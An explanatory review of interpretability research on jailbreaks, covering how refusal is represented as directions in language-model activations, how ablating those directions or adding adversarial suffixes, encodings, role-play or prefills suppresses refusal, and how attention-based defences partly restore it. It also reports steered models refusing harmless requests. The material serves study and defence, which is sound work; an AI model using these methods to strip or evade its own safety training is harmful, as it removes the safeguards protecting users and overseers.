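# Jailbreaks as suppression of safety-related activations in language models

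## How refusal is measured inside a language model

A jailbreak is an input that makes a language model comply with a request it would refuse if asked plainly. Developers train chat models to refuse requests for help with crimes, weapons or harassment, but users and researchers have kept finding wordings that get an answer anyway since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. According to one of several explanations, the numbers a model computes while reading a harmful request normally carry a measurable sign that the request is harmful or that a refusal is coming, and a jailbreak works by weakening that sign. Here, "safety signal" means any measured internal activity linked to recognising harm or to refusing, and "suppression" means a fall in such a signal compared with the same request asked plainly.

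Any assessment of the suppression explanation depends on what researchers measure, where in the model they measure it, and how they interpret changes in the measurement.

### From text to reply

A chat model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up a list of numbers for each token and passes these lists through a stack of layers that each change them. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation and has thousands of entries. In each layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a small network called a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms each token's list separately.

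The attention and MLP parts each add their output to a running total, called the residual stream, without overwriting what was there. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal computations of neural networks, describes the residual stream at any layer as the token's starting numbers plus everything these parts have added so far. Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can measure how much one part contributed to it, or add or remove a quantity by hand and see the effect on the reply.

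After the last layer, the model turns the final token's activation into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It picks one token, appends it to the text and runs again. Experimenters usually have the model pick the most probable token every time, so that any difference between two replies comes from the input, not chance.

Before a user's message reaches the model, software wraps it in a chat template, which adds a marker before the text to open the user's turn and a few tokens after it to close that turn and open the model's. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) calls all the template tokens after the user's text the post-instruction tokens. Activations at a token cannot depend on later tokens, so only those at the last token of the user's text and at the post-instruction tokens can reflect the whole request before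 the reply begins. Researchers take most measurements of refusal at these positions. Papers differ on where the instruction ends. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2024) measures activations at the last instruction token, but equates that token with the tag that closes the instruction.

### What safety training adds, and how jailbreaks get round it

Developers first train a model to predict the next token in a very large body of text, a stage called pretraining. They then train it to follow instructions and to refuse certain requests, mostly by rewarding replies that people or other AI systems prefer. These aims all shape the same weights. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) point to the training objective of InstructGPT, the OpenAI model on which they say GPT-4 is based. That objective penalises the model for drifting from its pretrained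 version and includes a term for performance on the pretraining text.

Safety training seems to leave most of what the model knows in place. Ball and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis by Andrew Lee and others, which found that one common training method left the model's toxic knowledge intact and added only a small offset, spread over many layers, that steered the model away from toxic replies. The suppression explanation is appealing partly because the right input might cancel such a small offset.

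Jailbreaks fall into a few broad families. An adversarial suffix is a string, usually meaningless to people, that an optimisation program finds and the attacker adds to the end of the request. In persuasion, the attacker gives reasons to help, such as a professional need or an appeal to authority. In role-play, the attacker asks the model to answer as a character who follows no rules. Encoding and code framing turn the request into a cipher or a programming task, so that it no longer resembles the requests used in safety training. A prefill is text placed at the start of the model's reply, which the model must then continue. It requires an interface that lets the attacker write part of the reply.

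### The behavioural explanation of 2023

Before anyone had looked closely at activations, Wei and colleagues attributed jailbreaks to two failure modes that arise from how developers train models. Under competing objectives, a prompt makes the model's training to follow instructions and write probable text conflict with its safety training. For example, a prompt may tell the model to open its reply with an agreeable phrase. The model follows this instruction because it is harmless in itself, and a refusal is then very improbable text. Under mismatched generalisation, the model can understand the prompt because of its pretraining, but its safety training didn't cover prompts of that kind.

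They tested the idea on GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude v1.3 and the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo, using 30 methods and 32 harmful prompts that came from the two companies' own safety testing, and labelled the replies by hand. On GPT-4, the agreeable opening got on-topic answers to 22% of the prompts, compared with 6% for a neutral greeting. Instructions that ruled out the usual phrases of refusal got 25%, while instructions that encouraged those phrases got none. The telling case for mismatched generalisation was Base64, a standard way of writing data as text characters. GPT-4 answered 34% of the requests written that way. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 3%, and 91% of its replies were unclear, mainly because it could not read the encoding. The more capable GPT-4 was more exposed because it had learned to read an encoding that its safety training apparently had not covered.

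Training against one family of attacks did not protect against the others. Claude v1.3 refused every role-play attack in the set, but at least one other method worked for each of the 32 prompts.

*A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still treats the two failure modes as a prominent hypothesis, but adds that the specific reasons safeguards fail are not well enough understood. Both failure modes are claims about training, and they leave open what the model computes when it fails. When a model complies with an encoded harmful request, it may never have registered the harm, as mismatched generalisation might imply, or it may have registered the harm and still not refused, as Ball and colleagues suggest. Both readings fit the same behaviour. Wei and colleagues could not settle such questions because they had no access to the internals of GPT-4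 or Claude. They described their confirmation as indirect and asked whether later work could interpret the results of safety training mechanistically.

### Directions, projections and cosines

A single neuron is a poor place to look for a safety signal, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. Most researchers look instead for a direction, which is a fixed pattern across the thousands of numbers in the model's activations, like an arrow in a space with one axis per number. The linear representation hypothesis is the assumption that concepts correspond to such directions. Barez and colleagues regard it as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. Using refusal as their example, they caution that a direction that steers it may not be the only form in which the model represents it.

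The most common way to find a direction is the difference in means. Researchers run the model on a set of harmful requests and average the activations at a chosen layer and token, do the same for harmless requests, and subtract the second average from the first. Arditi and colleagues did this with 128 requests of each kind at every layer and post-instruction token, which gave them one candidate direction per layer and token pair. They then tested the candidates on another 32 requests of each kind and kept the one that worked best, judged by whether removing it stopped refusals and adding it caused them. They call this the refusal direction.

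The subtraction captures whatever differs between the two sets. If the harmful requests are also longer or ruder, the resulting direction also reflects length or rudeness. Ball and colleagues tried to limit this by having ChatGPT rewrite each harmful question into a harmless one that kept most of the words and the sentence structure. Even then, models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones, so a direction found this way may represent harm, refusal or a mixture of the two. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that they named their direction for what it does, and that it could represent something closer to "harm" or "danger".

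Suppose, for example, that activations had three entries instead of thousands, and that the average activation was (3, 1, 2) for harmful requests and (1, 1, 0) for harmless ones. The difference in means would be (2, 0, 2), with a length of about 2.83.

A harmful request might have the activation (4, 2, 1). Its projection onto the direction is the amount of the activation that lies along the arrow. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products gives 8 + 0 + 2 = 10, and dividing by the length of the arrow gives 3.54. The cosine similarity is this projection divided by the length of the activation, here 4.58. The result, 0.77, measures how closely the activation points the same way as the arrow, on a scale from −1 to 1.

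| Activation | Projection | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 2, 1), the plain request | 3.54 | 0.77 |
| (2, 2, −1) | 0.71 | 0.24 |
| (4, 8, 1) | 3.54 | 0.39 |

If a jailbreak moved the activation to (2, 2, −1), both the projection and the cosine would drop sharply, as they should, because this activation is the original with one full copy of the direction subtracted. In the last row, (4, 8, 1), only the middle entry has grown. The direction is zero in that entry, so the projection stays at 3.54, but the cosine falls by half because the activation is longer. A lower cosine therefore need not mean a weaker signal. It may mean that the activation now carries much more unrelated information, as one might expect when a jailbreak wraps a short request in a page of story.

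Published results use different measures. Ball and colleagues report cosines. Arditi and colleagues use the cosine for whole activations and the projection for what individual attention heads (the parallel units that make up attention) add to the stream. Barez and colleagues define projection without dividing by the length of the arrow, so the toy request would score 10. Scores defined this way can be compared within one direction, but not safely across directions of different length.

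The cosine is still useful because transformers, the type of network these models use, rescale the stream before each attention or MLP component processes it. A signal of fixed size in a much larger activation may therefore reach later layers diluted. More papers should report both the cosine and the signal's size, so that readers can tell dilution from removal.

### Reading a signal and changing it

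Besides projection, researchers can read a signal with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property, such as "harmful" or "harmless", from activations. The usual probe is linear, meaning it computes a weighted sum of the entries plus a constant. Its weights define a direction found by training instead of subtraction. High accuracy shows that the information is present but not that the model uses it, because later layers may ignore it. A flexible enough probe can also succeed by fitting noise, so Barez and colleagues recommend training the same probe on random labels and reporting how much better it does on the real ones.

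Unlike probes and differences in means, a sparse autoencoder does not require anyone to decide beforehand which property to look for. It is a second network that represents each activation as a few active features from a very large dictionary, then rebuilds the activation from them. Training penalises both the error in the rebuilt activation and the total strength of the active features, so the network learns to use few features. Ideally each feature has a meaning that a person can name, and some may concern harm or refusal. However, features can change from one training run to the next, and the rebuilt activation only approximates the original.

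All of this is observation, and to learn what a signal does one has to change it while the model runs. In steering, the researcher adds a multiple of a direction to the activations, or subtracts it. In the toy example, adding (2, 0, 2) to the harmless average gives exactly the harmful average. Directional ablation removes an activation's component along a direction altogether. For an activation x and a direction r̂ scaled to length 1, the formula is

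x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂

which turns (4, 2, 1) into (1.5, 2, −1.5), an activation with a projection of zero. Arditi and colleagues apply this at every layer and every token, so that the model can never represent the direction at all.

Activation patching replaces activations in one run of a model with values from another. For example, one can save the model's activations on a plain harmful request, then run it on the jailbroken version and substitute the saved values at one layer or attention head, leaving the rest of the computation to proceed as usual. The change in the output measures how much those values matter. One can also patch a single direction. Suppose the jailbroken activation is (2, 2, −1) and the plain request's is (4, 2, 1). They differ only along the direction (1, 0, 1), so replacing the component along that direction fully restores the plain request's activation. Real activations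 also differ in other directions, so patching one direction removes only part of the difference.

### Four tests for the suppression explanation

It is easy to find a signal that falls under some jailbreak, but it takes much more evidence to show that the fall explains why the model failed to refuse. Barez and colleagues ask whether a behaviour breaks down without the proposed mechanism, whether the mechanism can produce the behaviour by itself, and whether interfering with it leaves other behaviour unchanged. They use randomly chosen components of the same size as the comparison. Similar standards lead to four tests for jailbreaks.

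The comparison test checks whether the signal falls more in successful jailbreaks than in failed ones. Without the failed ones, researchers cannot tell whether the drop helps cause compliance or is only a side effect of the prompt, since any long preamble might lower the cosine similarity whether or not the model complies. Ball and colleagues measured the harmfulness signal on successful jailbreaks and found it reduced in most of their models. But the types of jailbreak with the largest reductions did not have the highest success rates, and they describe their evidence as correlational. The fairest comparison is between successful and failed requests that use the same type of jailbreak.

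The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that a jailbreak gets answered, and its reliability depends on how the replies are judged. Arditi and colleagues report two scores, one from searching replies for stock phrases of refusal and one from Llama Guard 2, a model trained to flag harmful content, because a reply can avoid every stock phrase and still be useless. Ball and colleagues dropped one jailbreak for Qwen 14B after reading the replies. The automatic judges had given it a success rate of 85%, but the model had often just repeated the question.

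In the restoration test, researchers put the lost signal back during a successful jailbreak and check whether the model refuses again. The test needs a control because pushing activations in any direction disturbs a model. When Ball and colleagues subtracted a random vector of the same length as their real steering vectors, the success rate of jailbreaks that had worked every time fell to between 57% and 71%, depending on the model. Some of that drop came from replies that had broken down. A drop to 60% after restoring the signal would therefore not have shown that the signal mattered. Arditi and colleagues made models refuse even harmless requests by adding enough of the refusal direction, so a fair test restores the signal only to its level on the request without the jailbreak. It also checks that the model still answers a harmless question in the same jailbreak prompt.

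In the lowering test, researchers lower the signal on a plain harmful request, with no jailbreak text, and check whether the model complies. Directional ablation is the most extreme version, and Arditi and colleagues report that it makes models comply with requests they otherwise refuse. But ablation removes the whole component everywhere, while a jailbreak may remove only part of it at a few tokens. In the toy example, the jailbreak leaves 0.71 of an original 3.54, and a model might well still refuse at 0.71. A closer test lowers the signal by the same amount as the jailbreak does. If the model still refuses, the signal may still matter, because the model may hold the same information in more than one place and use the other copy.

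A signal can pass the lowering test, where lowering it makes the model comply, and still fail the comparison test, where it should fall reliably in successful jailbreaks. Passing the lowering test shows that suppressing the signal is one way to jailbreak a model, but not that a given jailbreak works that way. Conversely, a signal that falls reliably in successful jailbreaks but has no effect when researchers lower or restore it would be useful for detecting jailbreaks but would not explain why they work.

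The last requirement is that the result transfer to types of jailbreak that were not used to find it. Jailbreaks of one type often share most of their text, and Ball and colleagues found that the shifts they cause in activations cluster by type. A direction learned from a single type may therefore capture only the wording of a template. Their design addresses this problem fairly well. They built a separate steering vector from each type that worked on a given model, then tested it on 20 successful examples of every other such type, including adversarial suffixes that share no readable words with the rest. The vectors transferred to the other types. However, the study left out Base64 and the simple letter cipher ROT13, so it did not test transfer to the clearest example of mismatched generalisation that Wei and colleagues gave.

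## The refusal direction and the tests that support it

Much of the evidence for the suppression explanation comes from a 2024 experiment by Arditi and colleagues. They found a refusal direction in each of the 13 chat models they tested. The models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download and inspect their parameters. They came from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3) and had between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. Removing the refusal direction stopped the models from refusing most harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

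### Choosing one direction

Llama-3 8B has 32 layers and five post-instruction tokens, so the difference in means gave 160 candidate directions for that model. To compare them quickly, the researchers computed the odds that a reply would begin with a token that usually opens a refusal, such as the "I" of "I cannot", instead of generating full replies. They used 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests set aside for this purpose.

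They kept the candidate direction whose removal most reduced the odds of refusal on harmful requests. To qualify, a candidate had to make the model likely to refuse harmless requests when added, and leave the model's predictions on harmless requests almost unchanged when removed. They also excluded the last fifth of the layers, where a direction might simply represent the first word of a refusal.

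The direction was chosen for its effect on refusal across 64 requests, so its effect on those requests proves little. The evidence comes from testing it on requests that were not used to choose it.

### Removing it and adding it

Arditi and colleagues used directional ablation to erase the refusal direction from every activation and ran the models on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set whose ten categories include fraud, hacking and physical harm. Removing the direction reduced the share of Llama-3 8B's replies that contained a stock refusal phrase from 95% to 1%, and the share that Llama Guard 2 rated safe from 97% to 15%.

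The second figure stays higher partly because a reply can be harmless without being a refusal. When the researchers asked an altered Llama-3 70B for irrefutable evidence that the Earth is flat, it answered that there is none.

In the opposite experiment, the researchers added the difference in means at the layer it came from and gave the models 100 ordinary requests. The models refused requests they would normally answer. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list three health benefits of yoga because the information could be "dangerous and potentially harmful". The addition produced a false judgement of harm as well as a refusal, so this example is equally consistent with the direction representing harm or refusal.

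With the direction removed, Llama-3 8B could still write a standard refusal sentence when asked to repeat it, so removal did not work simply by preventing the model from writing the usual words of refusal. Removal also did little general damage. The model's average prediction error on the original model's replies to harmless requests rose only from 0.195 to 0.213. Subtracting a full copy of the direction, instead of removing whatever amount was present, stopped just as many refusals but raised the error to 0.441. Activations on harmless requests contain little of the direction to begin with, so subtracting a full copy pushes them well outside their normal range.

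These experiments show that refusal in the tested models depends heavily on one direction, but not that jailbreaks work by reducing activation along it. Arditi and colleagues examined that question for only one adversarial suffix, on the smallest Qwen model.

### System prompts, truthfulness and meaning

Removing the refusal direction was much less effective on some models when they had their default system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation. Arditi and colleagues measured this on 159 requests from HarmBench, another set of harmful requests. They first made the removal permanent by editing the weights, which is mathematically equivalent to ablation. The altered Llama-2 7B gave harmful answers to 79.9% of the requests without a system prompt and 22.6% with its default one. For the two larger Llama-2 models, the rate fell from just over 60% to below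 7% when the prompt was added. Qwen 7B hardly changed, at 74.8% without its prompt and 79.2% with it.

The researchers suggest that Llama-2 models may respond more strongly to system-level instructions. The Llama-2 prompt tells the model to avoid harmful, unethical or illegal content, while the Qwen prompt only tells the model that it is a helpful assistant. But this difference in wording doesn't seem to explain the results, because Qwen 7B still answered 75.5% of the requests when the researchers gave it the Llama-2 prompt. If Llama-2 models do respond more strongly to such instructions, they seem to have a second way to refuse: they can decline because their instructions tell them to, even when they can no longer represent the refusal direction.

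Removing the direction also lowered scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, by between 1.0 and 5.9 percentage points in all 13 models. Most other benchmark scores barely changed. Arditi and colleagues point out that TruthfulQA includes conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which are close to the subjects models refuse to discuss. When given a TruthfulQA question about why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships, the original Llama-3 8B rejected the premise, whereas the altered version offered reasons for official secrecy. The direction therefore seems to help models challenge a user's premise as well as refuse requests.

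It is still unclear what the direction represents, as the researchers acknowledge. Arditi and colleagues checked base models, which have been pretrained but not trained to refuse, in four model families or sizes. The base models' activations already had a high cosine similarity with the corresponding chat model's refusal direction on harmful requests, and a low one on harmless requests. This suggests that safety training made use of an existing representation, perhaps of harm.

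Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, reached a different conclusion for OLMo-3-7B. He computed one direction in the base model and another in the chat model, using the same kind of contrast. Their cosine was only 0.155, about twice what he would expect from chance, so he regards the chat model's direction as mostly new. The two measurements could both be right, because harmful and harmless requests can differ along the chat model's refusal direction in a base model even if the largest difference between them lies elsewhere. But the disagreement makes it harder to treat "refusal direction" as the name of one well-understood thing.

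### Many directions that control refusal

The claim in the 2024 paper's title, that a single direction mediates refusal, can mean either that controlling one direction is enough to control refusal or that the model has only one such direction. The experiments support the first reading, and later work has mostly challenged the second.

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found refusal directions by optimising for their effects instead of averaging activations. They optimised each direction so that removing it made the model answer harmful requests, adding it made the model refuse, and removing it left replies to harmless requests largely unchanged. Removing these directions lowered TruthfulQA scores by about 40% less, on average, than removing the difference in means. Gemma 2 2B's score fell from 55.8 to 47.8 when they removed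 the difference in means, but only to 51.4 when they removed the optimised direction. Part of the larger loss therefore came from an imprecise estimate of the direction.

They then looked for whole regions of directions that control refusal, which they call concept cones. A cone starts from several arrows b₁ to b_N, each of length 1 and perpendicular to the others, and contains every combination

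λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λ at least zero

except the one in which every λ is zero. With two arrows, the cone is the quarter of a plane between them. The weights cannot be negative, because a negative weight would push against refusal while the others pushed towards it.

To test a cone, Wollschläger and colleagues drew 256 directions from it at random and measured how often removing each one led to harmful answers. They found working cones with up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested. But as the number of dimensions rose, the weakest directions in the cone became much less effective, especially in smaller models. In Gemma 2 2B, the benefit of trying several directions levelled off at four dimensions.

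Even perpendicular directions may belong to the same mechanism. Removing one from an activation leaves the activation's projection onto the other unchanged at that point, but the next layer computes its output from the altered activation and may add less of the other direction. Wollschläger and colleagues found that removing either of two perpendicular refusal directions weakened the other in later layers.

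They therefore proposed a stricter criterion, representational independence, which two directions meet if removing either one leaves the activations' cosine similarity with the other unchanged at every layer examined. Searching under this constraint still produced several directions that controlled refusal, although each new one tended to be less effective than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of these directions together steadily increased the share of harmful requests answered, and removing four or more increased it further than removing the difference-in-means direction did. Removing the later directions should have added little if they were all versions of one signal.

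An optimiser with thousands of dimensions to search could find directions that disturb a model but that no real prompt would use. To check this, the researchers optimised adversarial suffixes to lower the model's activation along one of the independent directions. The suffixes lowered it substantially and succeeded on 36% of harmful requests, so ordinary input tokens can affect it. The directions may still be less distinct than they look, because the researchers optimised all of them towards the same target replies, which they had generated with the original difference-in-means direction.

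If a model has several independent refusal directions, a jailbreak could lower activation along one and leave the others unchanged. So stable activation along the standard refusal direction would not rule out suppression along another.

### Why one direction can still be enough

A model may decline because a request is dangerous, because it lacks information or because it cannot do what the user wants. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories of refusal, including wrongful refusals of harmless requests. They used Gemma-2 9B, Llama-3 8B and Qwen 7B. On Gemma, the cosine between two categories' directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were almost perpendicular.

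Yet adding any of these directions had much the same effect. At the reported strength, Gemma refused at least 92% of the requests it should refuse and at least 93% of the harmless ones with every direction. Differences between directions are hard to detect when the model refuses nearly everything, but the researchers also report a similar trade-off across directions at lower strengths. The directions differed mainly in how they changed the wording of the responses. Those from questions that treat the model as a person led it to stress that it was not human, while those from incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion.

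Removing a direction gave less uniform results. Joad and colleagues took requests that each model had refused and measured how many it stopped refusing after the removal. They compared the 11 category directions with one computed from a mixture of all the categories.

| Model | Least effective category direction | Most effective category direction | Mixed direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 0.9% | 73.5% | 87.1% |
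| Llama-3 8B | 14.1% | 39.1% | 69.5% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.0% | 14.1% | 81.1% |

The mixed direction, though still a single direction, works far better than most of the directions that went into it. Joad and colleagues attribute this to a shared core of features. Using sparse autoencoders on Gemma and Llama, they found a small set of features that recurred across types of refusal and many that were specific to one type or style. Each category direction would then be a different mixture of shared and specific features.

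In an idealised example of how this could work, each category's direction is c + s, where c is the shared core and s is specific to that category. All these parts have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, so any two category directions have a cosine of 0.5, close to the values found on Gemma. Adding either direction raises the core by the same amount, so the model refuses in both cases.

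If an activation equals one category's direction, removing another category's direction from it leaves half of the core, which may be enough for a refusal. Averaging all 11 directions keeps the core at full strength but shrinks each specific part to one eleventh. Removing this average from the same activation takes out the core completely. Real directions are much messier, but the arithmetic explains how several directions can exist, why adding any of them works, and why a broad average is best for removal. Arditi and colleagues drew their harmful requests from three datasets covering many kinds of harm, so their average may have isolated the core in the same way.

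The removal figures need some caution. Joad and colleagues also write that removing their main safety direction made safety refusals collapse on another set of requests, but in the pooled test, removing it reversed only 1.8% of Gemma's refusals. That gap is large even for different test sets.

Two other papers from 2026 support the distinction between whether a model refuses and how it explains the refusal. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, adding a direction from either kind of refusal generally made models refuse more often. The knowledge-based direction led them to cite a lack of knowledge, while the safety-based direction led them to cite safety. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* reports a similar difference in style in Gemma-2 9B, although the interventions caused only seven or eight refusals among 50 harmless questions.

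The number of directions needed also depends on the kind of refusal. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) counts refusal as one-dimensional if a single direction can reliably both cause and prevent it, and further directions add little. Safety refusals met this standard, but even five directions failed to reliably control refusals in other contexts. Separating these cases makes much of the dispute look less serious. For ordinary requests that models refuse on safety grounds, one well-chosen direction is usually enough, though others also work.

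Much of refusal may lie along one direction partly because of how developers write their training examples. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, traced the direction in a one-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model to the first tokens of the refusals used in training. Those refusals tended to begin the same way, so training repeatedly changed the activations in similar directions. In controlled experiments, more varied openings spread refusal over more dimensions and could make it harder to remove.

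### Newer models and closed models

The finding has held up on several newer models. Reblitz-Richardson removed the direction from OLMo-3-7B, released in 2025, and refusals fell from 25% of the test requests to none. This was a fairly weak test, because the model refused so few requests even before the change. He also studied GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI that writes out its reasoning before it answers. When he started that reasoning with an argument that the request was harmful, the model refused all seven harmless requests he tried. When he started it with an argument that the request was innocent, the model answered six of ten requests it had previously refused. The samples are small, but they suggest that refusal in this model also depends on the reasoning it writes.

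He also found that removing the refusal direction from the older Llama-3.1-8B cut its accuracy on moral judgements from 75% to about 60%, while removing random directions hardly affected it. Removing the refusal direction from OLMo-3 barely changed its moral judgement.

*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) runs the removal and addition experiments as checks on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and finds the expected effects. Removal left the probability of the correct answer to multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects essentially unchanged, so it did not seem to affect the underlying knowledge. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (Winninger, 2026) gives preliminary evidence of several refusal dimensions in the Qwen 3 family. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) extends removal tests to Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma 4 31B, both released in 2026, and concludes that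 refusal has not become uniformly harder to remove.

The refusal direction does not seem to depend on attention, either. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) studied Falcon-Mamba-7B, which carries information between tokens in a continually updated state instead of using attention. They mapped a transformer's refusal direction into Falcon-Mamba's activation space and removed it. This increased harmful answers about as much as removing Falcon-Mamba's own refusal direction did, while a random direction had far less effect. The transfer also worked on a model that combines attention with a continually updated state, and more weakly on another architecture, RWKV-6.

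In two transformers, Bosco and Srinivasan could strengthen refusal with a direction estimated from the attention output, but not with one estimated from the residual stream. This is hard to reconcile with the 2024 experiments, in which Arditi and colleagues used the residual stream successfully in all 13 of their models. Bosco and Srinivasan had a different aim, which was to restore refusals under jailbreaks, but the contrast suggests that success depends on details of the method. In another difficult case, *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) found that no single direction restored refusal against a strong prefill.

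Outside researchers cannot run these experiments on closed models, because removing or adding a direction requires access to the activations or weights. Companies that offer a model only through an app or an API normally provide neither. Arditi and colleagues warn that their result may not hold for proprietary or larger models, and Joad and colleagues make no claim about models with 70 billion parameters or more. We would learn more if a developer ran the same tests on its own flagship model and published the results than from another replication on an open model with eight billion parameters.

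## How adversarial suffixes weaken the refusal signal

Unlike directional ablation, an adversarial suffix requires only text input, and it is the clearest case of such input weakening the refusal signal. Arditi and colleagues studied one suffix known to work on Qwen 1.8B. They took 128 harmful requests that the model refused and ran each one unchanged, with the suffix, and with a random string of the same length. They also ran 128 harmless requests that the model answered.

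"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" measured the cosine similarity between the activation and the refusal direction at each layer, at the last token before the reply. The similarity was high for plain harmful requests and stayed high when a random string followed them. With the effective suffix, it fell to roughly the level of harmless requests. The result for random strings rules out the possibility that any extra text of that length would have lowered the similarity.

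A second measurement makes it unlikely that the cosine fell only through dilution. Projecting the outputs of individual attention heads onto the refusal direction showed that the heads which normally add most to it added far less when the effective suffix was present, so the model was producing less of the signal.

### Why the loss must come after the request

Adding a suffix does not change the activations on the request's tokens at any layer, because activations cannot depend on later tokens. If the model computed some sign of harm while processing the request, those activations still contain it.

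Suppose a request takes up tokens 1 to 12, the suffix tokens 13 to 32, and the closing template tokens 33 to 37. Adding the suffix doesn't change the activations at tokens 1 to 12. The template text is also the same, but its tokens can now attend to the 20 suffix tokens. The reply starts from the activation at token 37. Only attention moves information between tokens, so it has to carry any sign of harm from the request to token 37, either directly or through tokens in between. The suffix must therefore interfere with what attention delivers to the later tokens, or add something there that counteracts it.

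Where researchers take a measurement affects what they find. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that their result contrasts with a 2023 finding by Zou and others that suffixes barely changed a model's representation of harmfulness.

### Where the attention goes

An attention head assigns a weight to each token it can attend to, and the weights add up to 1. It multiplies the information it reads from each token by that token's weight, then adds the sum to the residual stream. The head's contribution to the refusal direction therefore depends on both the information in the tokens and how the head divides its attention among them.

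In a made-up example, an attention head would write 5 units of the refusal direction if it attended only to the request, and none if it attended only to the suffix. If the head puts 0.8 of its attention on the request, it writes 4 units. If the suffix reduces that share to 0.2, the head writes 1 unit, even though the request is unchanged.

Arditi and colleagues examined the eight attention heads that write most to the refusal direction on harmful requests, all of them in layers 10 to 14. These heads normally attend to the harmful instruction. When the effective suffix was added, they attended to the suffix instead, which the researchers call hijacking. Random strings caused a much smaller shift.

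The attention and the refusal signal changed together, but the researchers did not restore the original attention to see whether refusals returned. They also say that their analysis is not a full explanation and covers only one model and one suffix. They had picked that suffix because it worked on many different requests, which is unusual, and later work suggests that such suffixes show the attention shift most strongly.

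### Successful and failed suffixes

Comparing a single effective suffix with random strings only partly meets the comparison test, because a random string is not a failed attack. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) made the fairer comparison on a large scale in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*. They studied Qwen2.5 3B, Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 2 7B and Vicuna 13B, using suffixes from GCG, the most widely studied method of producing them. For each model, they had 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests. They tried every suffix on the 99 requests it had not been made for, giving 990,000 combinations per model.

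The three least successful suffixes on each model lowered the activation's cosine similarity with the refusal direction only slightly, while the three most successful lowered it a great deal. Across all the combinations, a larger drop in the activation's projection onto the refusal direction went with a higher chance of success in all four models. Dilution cannot explain this result, because it was measured with the projection rather than the cosine. Each increase of one standard deviation in the drop multiplied the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by about 3.6 in Llama 3.2 and about 35 in Llama 2, with the other two models in between.

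Two other quantities helped to predict jailbreak success. The first was the strength of the refusal signal on the plain request. In a joint analysis of all the measures, requests with a stronger initial signal were harder to jailbreak in every model except Llama 3.2, where the effect was too small to distinguish from chance. The second was how far the suffix moved the activation in directions perpendicular to refusal. When this measure was analysed alone, more movement was associated with more success in every model, but in the joint analysis its effect turned negative in Vicuna and Llama 2.

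This is good evidence that successful suffixes suppress the signal more than failed ones do, and it supports the suppression explanation more strongly than any earlier comparison. The measures together accounted for about 69% of the variation in success on Qwen2.5 but only 19% on Llama 3.2. Most of the variation on Llama 3.2 therefore has other causes, perhaps including changes along refusal directions that the standard one misses. The results are also correlations, so a suffix that lowers the refusal signal may succeed mainly because of its other effects.

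### Countering the attention shift

If suffixes work by drawing attention away from the request, undoing the shift should bring refusals back. Three groups have tried versions of this.

Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Attention Slipping*, first measured the shift in attention in four models with seven to nine billion parameters. They divided the share of attention on the harmful request by the share it received with no jailbreak text around it. In Gemma 2 9B, the median ratio across all heads was about 0.8 with the initial, unoptimised suffix and about 0.3 with the final one. Both suffixes were 60 tokens long, so length does not explain the drop from 0.8 to 0.3.

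They then changed the attention calculation so that each head concentrated on fewer tokens of the prompt. They tested this on a mixture of suffixes and other jailbreaks that had all succeeded before the change. On average, 51% still succeeded, ranging from 28% on Gemma 2 9B to 75% on Mistral 7B. The models' ordinary answers got slightly worse. A judge preferred them to a reference model's 80.7% of the time, down from 83.2%.

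Hu and colleagues' success rates do not distinguish a restored refusal from a confused reply. Attention may return to the request and set off a refusal. But they point out that the heads might instead concentrate on the jailbreak text, and the model could then lose track of what the user asked for and produce something harmless by accident.

Ben-Tov and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, tested the route from the suffix to the template tokens more directly. They worked mainly on Gemma 2 2B, with further checks on Qwen2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.1 8B. They blocked the flow of information from the suffix to the final template tokens in about 1,000 successful GCG jailbreaks, and found that the attacks depended on this flow. They also scored how strongly the suffix dominated the information reaching those tokens. Suffixes that worked on many different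 requests scored higher than those that worked on few, so the suffix in the 2024 study was probably a favourable case for seeing the effect.

Damping this dominance while the model ran cut attack success by at least half, with little loss in usefulness on other tasks. The initial success rate of about 60% reflected the chosen mixture of prompts, so the proportional fall is more informative than the rates themselves. Many attacks still succeeded, either because the damping was incomplete or because some suffixes work in another way.

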